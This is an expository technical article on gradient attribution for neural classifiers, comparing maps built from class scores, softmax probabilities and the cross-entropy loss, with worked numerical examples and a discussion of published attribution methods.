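# Loss gradients and class-score gradients for attributing features in neural classifiers

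## Classifiers, class scores and gradient attribution

Gradient attribution methods find which parts of an input a neural network's output depends on. A network computes its output through differentiable steps, so anyone who has its weights can calculate the derivative of an output number with respect to every pixel of a photograph or any quantity inside the network. The pixel derivatives, laid out over the photograph, form an attribution map, also called a saliency map. People use these maps to debug networks and to check individual predictions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, where a doctor who can see which part of the scan led to the prediction can allow for the network's weaknesses.

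A gradient attribution map for a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into classes) can use the derivative of the raw score for a class, the probability computed from that score, or the training loss. These choices can produce different maps for the same image and network.

### From pixels to loss

*Model Interpretation for Pretrained Deep Learning Models*, a tutorial for Captum, uses one photograph of a large water bird as its example. Captum is Meta's attribution library for PyTorch networks. The classifier in the tutorial is ResNet-18, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

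The input picture has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total. Layers of convolutions turn these into internal features. Each feature is a grid of numbers, called a "feature map" or "channel", with high values where a particular pattern occurs in the picture. Patterns in early layers include edges, and those in later layers can resemble parts of objects. For each class $k$, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the final features plus a constant. The result is the *class score*, $z_k$, which much of the literature calls a logit. It can be any real number.

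The softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them sum to one, so the probability of one class can rise only if the sum of the others falls. For the bird, the softmax probability of "goose" is 0.457, and the probabilities of the other 999 classes sum to 0.543.

Training also requires a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the picture's true class, given by its label. If the bird photograph were labelled "goose", its loss would be $-\log 0.457$, or about 0.78. The loss falls to zero as $p_y$ approaches one and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. A training program calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights by working backwards through the layers (back-propagation), then shifts the weights to reduce the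 loss. Attribution uses the same backward pass but holds the weights fixed and takes the derivatives with respect to the features or the pixels.

### What a gradient measures

Let $S$ be the scalar being differentiated. The derivative $\partial S/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which $S$ changes when the feature $x_i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate using this number with a linear model. If the score for a class is $w^T x + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear over the whole space of images, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the gradient. A small change to a pixel with a large gradient would change $S$ a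 lot.

A gradient measures local sensitivity, which is easily confused with contribution, meaning how much a feature present in the picture helped produce the output. Suppose a picture contains no beak and the network's beak feature is zero. The gradient of the goose score with respect to that feature may be large, because adding a beak would raise the score, but the feature contributed nothing to the picture's actual score.

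The gradient can also be zero for a feature that contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0, even though the output's increase from 0 to 1 is due entirely to $x$.

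This also happens in real classifiers. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, brightens a photograph of a fireboat step by step from black to normal exposure and tracks the probability of the class "fireboat". The probability climbs early, then largely levels off over the last 40 per cent of the path, where the average pixel gradient falls close to zero. The final probability is only about 40 per cent, so the curve doesn't level off because the probability is nearing 100 per cent.

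### Four ways to use a gradient

The plain gradient map is the oldest and simplest of the methods relevant here. Simonyan and colleagues run one backward pass from the class score to the pixels, take the absolute value of each derivative, and keep the largest of the three colour-channel values at each pixel. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the map doesn't distinguish pixels that would raise the score if brightened from pixels that would lower it.

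Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* justifies this with the linear model, where each feature contributes its weight times its value to the output. The multiplication gives the absent beak an attribution of zero, because its feature value is zero. It doesn't help with the flat function, where the derivative at $x = 2$ is zero and the product is still $2 \times 0 = 0$.

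Grad-CAM works on internal features instead of pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted maps that change when the class changes. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, they found that Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient map, gave nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog". Their method takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer (here $k$ counts channels) and differentiates the score $z_c$ of the chosen class $c$ with respect to every entry. Averaging those derivatives over all $Z$ positions gives each channel a single weight, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels with its negative values set to zero:

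$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heatmap} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper, and software enlarges it to fit the image. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its features are the most abstract that still have a position in the image. They drop the negative values, reasoning that those regions probably belong to other classes.

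Integrated Gradients is the answer Sundararajan and colleagues give to the flat function. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of everything (for images, usually a black one), and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. It then multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

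For the flat function with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/2, by the distance, 2, gives $x$ an attribution of 1, which is correct. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called *completeness*. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over between 20 and 300 points on the line.

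Completeness means that the attributions add up to a change in $F$, which is a change in probability or in class score depending on which of the two $F$ represents.

### One method, several targets

Each of these methods differentiates a scalar. Grad-CAM's formula uses the class score $z_c$, but it can also be computed with the probability $p_c$ or the loss $L$, and the same is true of the other three methods. When the scalar is the loss, the convention is to flip the sign, because a feature that supports the true class lowers the loss.

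How much can the target matter? Here is an invented classifier small enough to check by hand. It has two features, "feathers" and "orange beak", both equal to 1 for the picture in question. The score for goose is $2 \times \text{feathers} + \text{beak}$, the score for swan is $2 \times \text{feathers}$, and the score for bus is always 0. That gives class scores of 3, 2 and 0 and softmax probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. With goose as the true class, the gradients are:

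| Number to differentiate | Feathers | Orange beak |
|---|---|---|
| Class score for goose | 2 | 1 |
| Softmax probability of goose | 0.050 | 0.208 |
| Cross-entropy loss, sign flipped | 0.070 | 0.295 |

Feathers matter twice as much as the beak when measured by the class score, but only about a quarter as much when measured by the loss. This is because feathers raise the goose and swan scores at the same rate, so they can increase the probability of goose only by reducing the probability of bus.

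More careful methods have the same problem. Gradient times input gives the same table, since both features equal 1. Integrated Gradients from a baseline with both features at zero gives feathers 2 and beak 1 for the class score, but roughly 0.14 and 0.24 for the probability, so the order flips again.

### What people differentiate in practice

There is no settled convention for which output to differentiate. Simonyan and colleagues use the class score. In a related technique that generates an image typical of a class, they tried the softmax probability but decided against it, since the probability can rise simply because the other classes' scores fall. Selvaraju and colleagues also use the score before the softmax, but they add that any differentiable output would work, including a word in a caption.

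*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) instead uses $S_c = \log p_c$ as the "class activation function" to differentiate in the usual general formula. When $c$ is the true class, this is the cross-entropy loss with its sign flipped. Zhang and Zhu compared maps from ordinary networks and networks trained on deliberately perturbed images to see whether the two rely on different features. They made most of the maps with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, using 100 copies. Their finding that the perturbation-trained networks respond mainly to the contours of objects is therefore a finding about loss gradients, although the maps' appearance doesn't show this.

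Integrated Gradients has been applied to both probabilities and class scores. Sundararajan and colleagues define it for a function with values between 0 and 1, a range that fits a probability but not a class score. The TensorFlow tutorial follows them and applies the softmax before differentiating. Nain (2020), in *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients*, an example for the Keras library, also uses a final layer with a softmax as the output. The Captum tutorial with the water bird applies the softmax to print "goose" with its probability of 0.457, but then passes Integrated Gradients the network without the softmax, so the heatmap explains a class score rather than the printed probability.

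*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) reports that some Grad-CAM implementations differentiate the softmax probability, even though the original Grad-CAM paper calls for the class score.

Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, think that most researchers have not noticed the difference, and they name the Captum and TorchRay libraries as places where the two are confused. One reason they give is that PyTorch classifiers usually have no final softmax, so a user who passes such a classifier to an attribution method gets the class score by default, whatever the method's inventors intended.

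Captum's current documentation leaves the choice of what to differentiate to the user. According to Captum's *FAQ*, the `target` setting selects one scalar per example from the model's output. For a classifier, `target` is the index of a class, and the number differentiated for that class depends on what the model returns. According to its reference page, Captum's plain gradient method accepts a model's forward function "or any modification of it". The example on that page uses a model that returns class probabilities, so setting `target=3` there differentiates a probability. The same setting on the bird tutorial's network would differentiate a class score. To differentiate another quantity, such as the loss or a sum of several outputs, the user has to write a small wrapper function that computes it. Xplique, a similar library, makes the choice more explicit. Its Integrated Gradients function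 has a setting for the output layer, and the documentation mentions "logits or after softmax" as options.

A caption such as "Integrated Gradients for the class goose" therefore doesn't specify exactly what a map shows. Two research groups could publish different maps of the same network under that caption, and the maps might differ only because one group left out the softmax. Neither group would necessarily be wrong, since in the invented classifier feathers do raise the goose score the most and the beak does distinguish the goose from the swan. We still need to work out which features each target highlights and what those features show about the classifier.

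## What the loss gradient contains

The loss gradient for a picture labelled "zebra" depends on the scores for zebra, horse, car and every other class. A feature can therefore have a large loss gradient without affecting the zebra score, or raise the zebra score and have a loss gradient of zero. A short calculation gives each rival class's exact contribution. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, call the class-score gradient the "logit-gradient" and the gradient of the loss the "loss-gradient".

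### Deriving the decomposition

Putting the softmax formula into $L = -\log p_y$ gives the loss in terms of class scores:

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

The true class's score $z_y$ appears twice, once on its own and once inside the sum. Now write $\nabla$ for the list of derivatives with respect to all the features, whether those are pixels or internal features. The derivative of the logarithm of a sum is the derivative of the sum divided by the sum, so the last term becomes $\sum_j \exp(z_j)\nabla z_j$ divided by $\sum_j \exp(z_j)$. Each $\exp(z_j)$ divided by that total is just $p_j$. With the sign flipped, so that positive numbers mean support for the true class:

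$$-\nabla L = \nabla z_y - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$$

The negative gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the class-score gradient of the true class minus the average of all class-score gradients, weighted by the softmax probabilities. *ECSEL* (2026), which presents a classifier with explicit equations for its class scores, derives the same difference for the softmax probability and describes it as a competition in which a feature raises the probability of a class only if its gradient for that class exceeds the probability-weighted average over all classes.

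The average still includes the true class, with weight $p_y$. Moving that part out of the sum leaves $(1 - p_y)\nabla z_y - \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \nabla z_k$. The rivals' probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$, so dividing each of them by $1 - p_y$ turns them into weights that add up to one. These are the rival weights, $a_k = p_k/(1 - p_y)$, and they put the loss gradient in its most useful form:

$$-\nabla L = (1 - p_y)\Big(\nabla z_y - \sum_{k \neq y} a_k \nabla z_k\Big)$$

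The bracketed term is a contrastive gradient, the class-score gradient minus the weighted average of the other classes' score gradients. It determines the pattern of the map. The factor $1 - p_y$ is a single number for the whole image, so it changes only the map's strength.

Wang and Wang reach the same weights starting from a class-score map. They wanted to subtract the other classes from the map in proportion to how strongly the classifier predicts each one, so they took a softmax over the class scores with the explained class left out, which again gives $p_k/(1-p_y)$.

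The bracket is also the exact gradient of the log-odds of the true class, $\log[p_y/(1-p_y)]$. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by writing the log-odds as $z_y - \log\sum_{k\neq y}\exp(z_k)$ and differentiating. One backward pass from the log-odds therefore gives the contrast without the factor $1-p_y$, however many classes there are.

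### Loss, log-probability and probability

The loss is the log-probability with its sign flipped, so their gradients differ only in sign. For the probability itself, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla p_y = p_y \nabla \log p_y = -p_y \nabla L$$

At any one input, $p_y$ is a single positive number, so the three gradients lie along the same line. Maps made from them look identical once software rescales each one for display and flips the sign of the loss gradient. This is why the feathers in the goose classifier above get about a quarter as much attribution as the beak under both the probability and the loss.

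Lerma and Lucas make a sign error in this relation, writing $-\exp(L)$ instead of $\exp(-L)$. Since $L = -\log p_y$, the correct relation is $p_y = \exp(-L)$. With $p_y = 0.6$, the error would change the factor between the two gradients from 0.6 to $1/0.6$, or about 1.67. The error doesn't affect their conclusions.

They also compared the probability and the log-probability on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. With ordinary Grad-CAM they could barely see a difference between the maps. In their example, the maps differed with RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that adds up gradients from a sequence of inputs between a baseline and the image. The formula accounts for both results. Grad-CAM uses gradients at one input, where the gradients of the two targets differ by a constant factor. Along a path, $p_y$ changes from step to step, so the two targets give different weights to the early and late steps.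 Integrated Gradients is also sensitive to the choice of target. For the goose classifier with a baseline of zero, feathers receive about 36 per cent of the total attribution with the probability and about 38 per cent with the log-probability.

The decomposition also holds for whole Grad-CAM heatmaps. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the heatmap for a softmax probability equals

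$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \,(E_c - E_k)$$

where $E_c$ and $E_k$ are the heatmaps that Grad-CAM makes from the class scores of class $c$ and rival $k$. (Several intermediate steps of the proof have the subtraction the wrong way round, but the final formula is right.) It works because Grad-CAM averages derivatives and multiplies them by feature maps, and both steps preserve sums and differences. The last step, setting negative values to zero, does not, so the formula applies to heatmaps before that step.

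That last step also makes the sign of the loss matter. Running Grad-CAM on the loss without flipping its sign discards the regions that support the true class and displays those that support competing classes.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has three classes and five internal features. For a photograph whose true class is zebra, it gives probabilities of 0.6 for zebra, 0.3 for horse and 0.1 for car. Each class score is a weighted sum of the features, so each class-score gradient is the list of weights for that class. The rival weights are $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$ for horse and $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$ for car.

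| Feature | Zebra weight | Horse weight | Car weight | Rival average | Zebra minus rival average | Negative loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Hooves | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Saddle | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Wheels | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The zebra column is the class-score gradient, and the last column is the contrast multiplied by $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$.

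The saddle doesn't enter the zebra score, yet only stripes have a larger loss gradient. A saddle would raise the horse score, and the softmax would then take probability away from zebra. Grass has the reverse problem. It raises the zebra score as much as hooves do, but it raises the other two scores equally and so changes no probability. (It is a small case of a common shift, the same quantity added to every class score.)

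Hooves have a smaller value in the loss gradient than in the class-score gradient. They raise the zebra and horse scores together, so they do little to distinguish a zebra from a horse, but they are evidence against a car. Their value of 0.2 in the loss gradient comes entirely from the car class, which has a probability of only 0.1.

### What absolute values hide

Many attribution maps show the absolute value of each derivative, as the original maps of Simonyan and colleagues do. Taking absolute values doesn't change the zebra's class-score gradient, because none of the zebra weights is negative. For the loss gradient, it gives stripes 0.8, saddle 0.6, hooves 0.2, wheels 0.2 and grass 0. A reader who saw this map labeled "zebra" would take the saddle for the second-best evidence of a zebra. Hooves and wheels would look equally relevant, although only hooves would help the zebra classification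 and wheels would hurt it.

Taking absolute values is therefore riskier with the loss than with the class score. In a class-score gradient, a feature counts against the class only if it lowers that class's score. In a loss gradient, a feature also counts against the true class if it raises a rival class's score without changing the true class's score, and a classifier with 1,000 classes has many such features.

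There are sensible reasons to drop the sign. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a standard criterion for network pruning, which removes parts of a network that make little difference. The criterion is the absolute value of the product of a feature's loss gradient and the feature's own value. It estimates how far the loss would move, in either direction, if the feature were set to zero. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifiers that combine several kinds of input, sums absolute values across channels so that positive and negative channels don't cancel. Both methods measure how much a feature matters to the output, and neither result should be read as a measure of support for a class.

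In *A matter of attitude*, Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) tested keeping the signs by splitting the usual map for the predicted class into a positive map of the pixels that raise the class's score when brightened and a negative map of those that raise it when darkened. They prefer two maps to one signed map because rescaling a signed map can turn zero into a medium brightness, which makes irrelevant pixels look important. They also tried an "active" map, which keeps only the pixels whose gradient is largest for the predicted class among all the classes, and an "inactive" map, which keeps only those whose gradient is smallest for the predicted class.

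They compared the maps with a deletion test, blacking out pixels in order of their supposed importance and checking how quickly the prediction changed. They measured the area under the curve of unchanged predictions, where a lower number means the map found more important pixels. For a ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the ordinary absolute-value map scored 0.23, and the positive and active maps both scored 0.11. For a pretrained ConvNeXt network on ten ImageNet classes, the absolute-value map scored 0.49, the positive map 0.37 and the active map 0.39.

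The sign clearly helps in this test, although the test favors it because painting a pixel black lowers its value, the change that a positive gradient predicts will reduce support for the class. An absolute-value map also includes pixels where darkening would increase that support. Comparing the class with its rivals gave no measurable benefit, and the positive map did slightly better than the active one in several of the tests.

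That weak result for the active map is weak evidence about the loss gradient, because the active map uses rivals only to filter pixels, and the pixels it keeps still have their class-score gradient values. In the zebra example, the saddle would be zero in all four of their maps. The active rule is also stricter than the loss gradient. If a feature's gradient for the true class is larger than its gradient for every rival, its negative-loss gradient must be positive. But the negative-loss gradient can also be positive when the true-class gradient is slightly smaller than one rival's and much larger than the others'.

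### When the saddle is absent

Even if the photograph contains no saddle, the loss gradient of −0.6 describes the effect of adding one. But gradient times input assigns zero to the missing saddle, as it does to the absent beak in the earlier example.

In an example photograph, the feature values are 0.35 for stripes, 0.55 for hooves, 1 for grass, and 0 for both saddle and wheels. The class scores are 2.25 for zebra, 1.55 for horse and 0.45 for car, which give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after rounding.

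| Feature | Value | Class-score gradient times input | Negative loss gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Hooves | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Saddle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The loss column no longer includes the saddle or the wheels, and the remaining features seem to explain reasonably well why the classifier prefers zebra. The class-score column correctly ranks grass first, since grass contributes more to the zebra score than any other feature, but this ranking would mislead anyone who wanted to know why the classifier didn't choose horse.

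Gradient times input measures how the output changes when a feature grows by a small percentage. *ECSEL* uses an equivalent quantity, the derivative of the output with respect to the logarithm of each feature. If a feature such as the saddle has a value of zero, its gradient times input is also zero, because a percentage increase leaves the value unchanged.

Multiplying the loss gradient by the input removes the features of rival classes only when those features are absent from the input. If the same zebra has a faint saddle of 0.35, the horse score rises to 2.25, equal to the zebra score, and each class has a probability of about 0.46. The negative loss gradient times input is then about −0.32 for the saddle and 0.38 for the stripes. The pruning criterion, which takes absolute values, would score the two features almost equally, although removing the saddle would lower the loss and removing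 the stripes would raise it.

The method also works less well on pixels. An internal saddle feature can be zero when there is no saddle, but the pixels on the zebra's back still have ordinary brightness values. Their loss gradients can include the effect of making the back look more like a saddle, and multiplying by the pixel values doesn't remove that part. A pixel map can therefore still show evidence about an object that isn't in the picture.

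### Reporting the two parts separately

The loss gradient alone can't distinguish a feature that affects all classes equally from one that affects none. It is zero for grass, and it would also be zero for a feature whose weights are all zero. Reporting the true class's gradient alongside the rival average distinguishes the two cases. These values are 1 and 1 for grass, 0 and 0 for the feature with zero weights, and 0 and 1.5 for the saddle.

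This takes two backward passes, one from $z_y$ and one from $\log\sum_{k \neq y}\exp(z_k)$, whose gradient is exactly the rival average. The rival average also equals $\nabla z_y + \nabla L/(1-p_y)$, but computing it this way divides one tiny number by another when the classifier is very confident. A map's caption can give $1 - p_y$, so that a reader who wants the loss gradient can subtract $\nabla z_y$ from the rival average and multiply by $1 - p_y$.

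The rival average can hide differences between rivals. The average for hooves is 0.5, which combines a weight of 1 for horse with a weight of −1 for car. Separating their effects requires a backward pass for each rival of interest. The rival weights help identify which rivals to check, since a rival with a weight of 0.001 can change the contrast noticeably only if its gradient is very large.

### Classifiers with two classes

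A yes-or-no classifier can have a single class score $z$, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability of yes, $p = 1/(1+\exp(-z))$. With no rival score to subtract, the negative loss gradient is $(1-p)\nabla z$ if the true answer is yes and $-p\nabla z$ if it is no. The loss map therefore has the same pattern as the class-score map, with the sign reversed when the true answer is no.

The same task can use two class scores and a softmax. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) shows that the softmax probability of the first class is the sigmoid of $z_1 - z_2$, so the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. The only rival class has a weight of 1, so the negative loss gradient for the first class is $(1-p_1)(\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2)$. If we remove the car from the zebra example, the contrast $\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2$ becomes 2 for stripes, −2 for the saddle and 0 for everything else.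 The zebra's class-score gradient is still 2 for stripes, 1 for hooves and 1 for grass.

Two versions of effectively the same classifier can have different class-score maps, an inconsistency that loss gradients don't have. For linear models, Wang and Wang prove that training by gradient descent makes the difference between the two softmax weight vectors equivalent to the single weight vector of the sigmoid version. The sigmoid model's class-score map corresponds to the difference between the softmax model's two maps, and neither of those two maps has to match it.

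*DiffGradCAM* also claims, mistakenly, that because softmax outputs sum to one, the gradient of the true class's score equals the negative sum of the other classes' score gradients. The relation holds for the probabilities, whose changes must cancel, but the class scores have no such constraint. In the zebra example, the stripes have a gradient of 2 for the zebra score, while their gradients for the other classes' scores sum to 0.

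### The true label or the predicted one

Computing the loss requires a label. When the classifier is right, the true and predicted labels are the same, so it doesn't matter which is used. Lerma and Lucas analyze the loss only on correctly classified inputs, to avoid mixing errors of prediction with errors of explanation. This excludes misclassified inputs, which are often the ones that most interest people debugging a classifier.

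Suppose the photograph in the example actually showed a horse wearing a striped rug. The features and probabilities are unchanged, so the classifier still predicts zebra with a probability of 0.6.

| Label in the loss | Stripes | Hooves | Saddle | Wheels | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse (true) | −1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Zebra (predicted) | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |

With the true label, the map shows that fewer stripes or a visible saddle would correct the mistake. With the predicted label, it shows what supports the mistake. The two maps have opposite signs for stripes and saddle but the same values for hooves and wheels, because zebra and horse have the same weights for those two features. In general, the difference between the maps equals the difference between the two class-score gradients, whatever the probabilities are. Here it is −2 for stripes and 2 for the saddle.

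Standard training code computes the loss with the true label. A deployed classifier has no true label, so a tool that explains its outputs has to use the predicted class. *GAUGE* considers this version of the loss but chooses the predicted class's score instead, to avoid saturation. A caption that says only "loss gradient" doesn't specify which label the map used.

### Averaging over many inputs

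Rescaling the map for a single input removes the factor $1-p_y$, but the factor remains when loss gradients are summed over many inputs, for example to rank a network's internal features by overall importance. Each input then counts in proportion to the probability the classifier gives to wrong answers.

| Probability of the true class | Factor on the contrast in the loss gradient | Factor in the probability gradient |
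|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

If the contrasts are equally large, one misclassified picture with a true-class probability of 0.01 counts as much in a summed loss gradient as 99 correctly classified pictures, each with a true-class probability of 0.99. A feature ranking from such a sum may mostly describe the classifier's errors. Such a ranking is reasonable for reducing the loss but misleading about how the classifier usually works.

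The probability gradient has the additional factor $p_y$, so its weight is largest at 0.5 and decreases on both sides. Maps from the loss and from the probability therefore can differ after averaging, even though they have the same pattern at each input. *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019) discusses this weighting for a method that trains tumour classifiers while penalising the size of their attribution maps. If the maps come from softmax probabilities, the penalty is strongest for samples with probabilities near 50 per cent. The paper argues that these are the wrong samples to restrict, because difficult training examples need a more flexible model than easy ones.

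Yu and colleagues give the best evidence that the factor matters in practice. They study training-data attribution, the attempt to find the training documents that led a language model to give a particular answer. A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) with a softmax over its vocabulary, so each token is a classification with its own probability. The usual methods average the loss gradients of all the tokens in a document. Tokens that the model predicts confidently contribute very little to that average, even if they contain the fact in question.

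Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so that they would know which documents taught each fact. In one setting, the model learned 50 facts from 50 documents each, alongside an equal number of irrelevant documents worded like the test questions. The attribution method compared gradients by their dot product, and its score was the fraction of a fact's 50 documents that it ranked in its top 50. Ordinary loss gradients scored 0.01. Replacing the loss with the negative log-odds, which removes the factor $1-p_y$ and leaves the rivals unchanged, raised the score to 0.35. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document gave 0.30 with the ordinary loss and 1.00 with the log-odds.

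These are gradients with respect to the model's weights, not its input features. The factor is the same for both, because it arises in the derivative of the loss with respect to the class scores, before the backward pass reaches the weights or the features. The experiment isolates the factor's effect unusually well, because only the size of each token's gradient changes, not its direction. It doesn't prove that an averaged map of image features would improve as much. The researchers built the setting with the perfect score to expose the problem, but the gain carried over to an existing benchmark, FTRACE-TREX. There they removed the documents that a method called TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. At the largest removal budget, the model's factual accuracy fell by 40 per cent with the log-odds and 8 per cent with the standard version.

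Dividing each input's loss gradient by $1-p_y$ has the same effect as using the log-odds. Inputs are no longer weighted by the classifier's confidence, though they still don't count equally because the contrasts vary in size. Yu and colleagues show that the length of the log-odds gradient with respect to the class scores is always between just over 1 and $\sqrt{2}$. For the zebra, this gradient is $(1, -0.75, -0.25)$, and its length is about 1.27.

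### When loss gradients cancel

Averages over labels have a different problem. Take one input and compute its negative loss gradient with each class in turn as the label, then average the results using the classifier's own probabilities. The answer is always zero:

$$\sum_y p_y \nabla \log p_y = \sum_y \nabla p_y = \nabla \sum_y p_y = \nabla 1 = 0$$

For the saddle, the values are −0.6 with the label zebra, 1.4 with horse and −0.6 with car. The average is $0.6 \times (-0.6) + 0.3 \times 1.4 + 0.1 \times (-0.6) = -0.36 + 0.42 - 0.06 = 0$. Averaging the class-score gradients with the same probabilities gives 0.6 for the saddle, so they don't cancel.

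Statisticians know this identity well, usually for derivatives with respect to a model's parameters. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) proves it in a few lines, and *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) uses it in its derivations. (The statistical "score" is $\nabla \log p$, not a class score.) The proof also works for input features, since the probabilities sum to one whatever the features are.

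Loss gradients can also cancel when the labels are not drawn from the classifier. If 100 photographs have the same features as the example, and 60 show zebras, 30 horses and 10 cars, the classifier's probabilities match the true proportions. The average loss gradient is then zero for every feature, including the stripes that the classifier relies on most. The average over a whole collection of pictures also cancels to the extent that the classifier's probabilities are right across that collection. A mean loss gradient therefore measures the remaining mismatch between the classifier and the labels, and it can be close to zero for a feature that the classifier uses all the time.

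*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) reports that the plain mean of the gradient tends to zero in a VGG network fine-tuned to recognise bird species, so it uses the average absolute value when comparing a pruning criterion with the gradient. Positive and negative gradients would cancel in this way if the network's probabilities roughly matched the labels across the pictures.

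Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation. Their averages over the three labels, weighted by the classifier's probabilities, are 0.96 for stripes, 0.84 for the saddle, 0.36 each for hooves and wheels, and 0 for grass. This is a fair ranking of how well the features separate the three classes, but it doesn't show which class a feature supports. To keep that information, one can fix a class, compute the signed contrast for that class on every picture, and average the results.

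## The case for the class score alone

The class-score gradient for zebra contains no horse or car gradients and no factor $1-p_y$. People who prefer it to the loss gradient consider both omissions advantages. Class-score gradients are also the more common choice in research on explaining classifiers, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), although that paper uses the negative log-probability to stay consistent with a theory of training.

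### Evidence for one class

Many questions about a classifier concern a single class. Someone who suspects that a classifier recognises zebras by the savannah behind them wants to know which features raise the zebra score. In the zebra example, stripes, hooves and grass all raise it. The loss gradient gives grass a value of zero, so it would hide the classifier's reliance on the background.

The class-score gradient also doesn't depend on which other classes the classifier includes. Suppose someone adds a fourth class, tiger, to the same classifier and leaves the existing weights unchanged. The tiger score has a weight of 2 on stripes and 0 on everything else, plus a constant that makes it equal to the zebra score for the photograph. The probabilities become 0.375 for zebra, 0.1875 for horse, 0.0625 for car and 0.375 for tiger, and the rival weights become 0.3 for horse, 0.1 for car and 0.6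 for tiger.

| Feature | Zebra class-score gradient, with or without tiger | Contrast without tiger | Contrast with tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Hooves | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Saddle | 0 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Wheels | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Grass | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

When a tiger class is added, stripes lose more than half their value in the contrast and tie with hooves, while grass goes from irrelevant to fairly important. Yet the classifier computes its zebra score exactly as before. If the question is which features the network uses as evidence for a zebra, it would be odd for the answer to change because another class was added.

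A defender of the contrast can correctly reply that stripes do less to decide between the classes once tigers are possible. The example also assumes fixed weights, and retraining with tigers would probably change the zebra score too. Adding the same quantity to every class score changes no prediction, so the argument also needs a reason to trust the particular zebra score that training produced.

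### The argument from generated images

The best-known reason for using class scores comes from a different task. Before turning to saliency maps, Simonyan and colleagues generated images that show what a network has learned about a class. They started from an all-zero image and adjusted its pixels by gradient ascent to maximise

$$z_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert^2$$

where the second term keeps the pixel values small. They then added the average training image, because the network had learned from pictures with that average subtracted. They chose the class score because an optimiser can raise a probability just by lowering the other classes' scores, and of their trial with the probability they report only that the results "were not visually prominent".

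We can solve the zebra example both ways by using its five features in place of pixels. Maximising the zebra score gives feature values in the proportions 2, 1, 0, 0 and 1, which describe a striped animal with hooves, on grass. Maximising the zebra probability with the same penalty gives stripes, some hooves, no grass, and negative values for the saddle and wheels. Because the average has been subtracted, a negative value means less of a feature than usual, so the second result partly represents not being a horse or a car.

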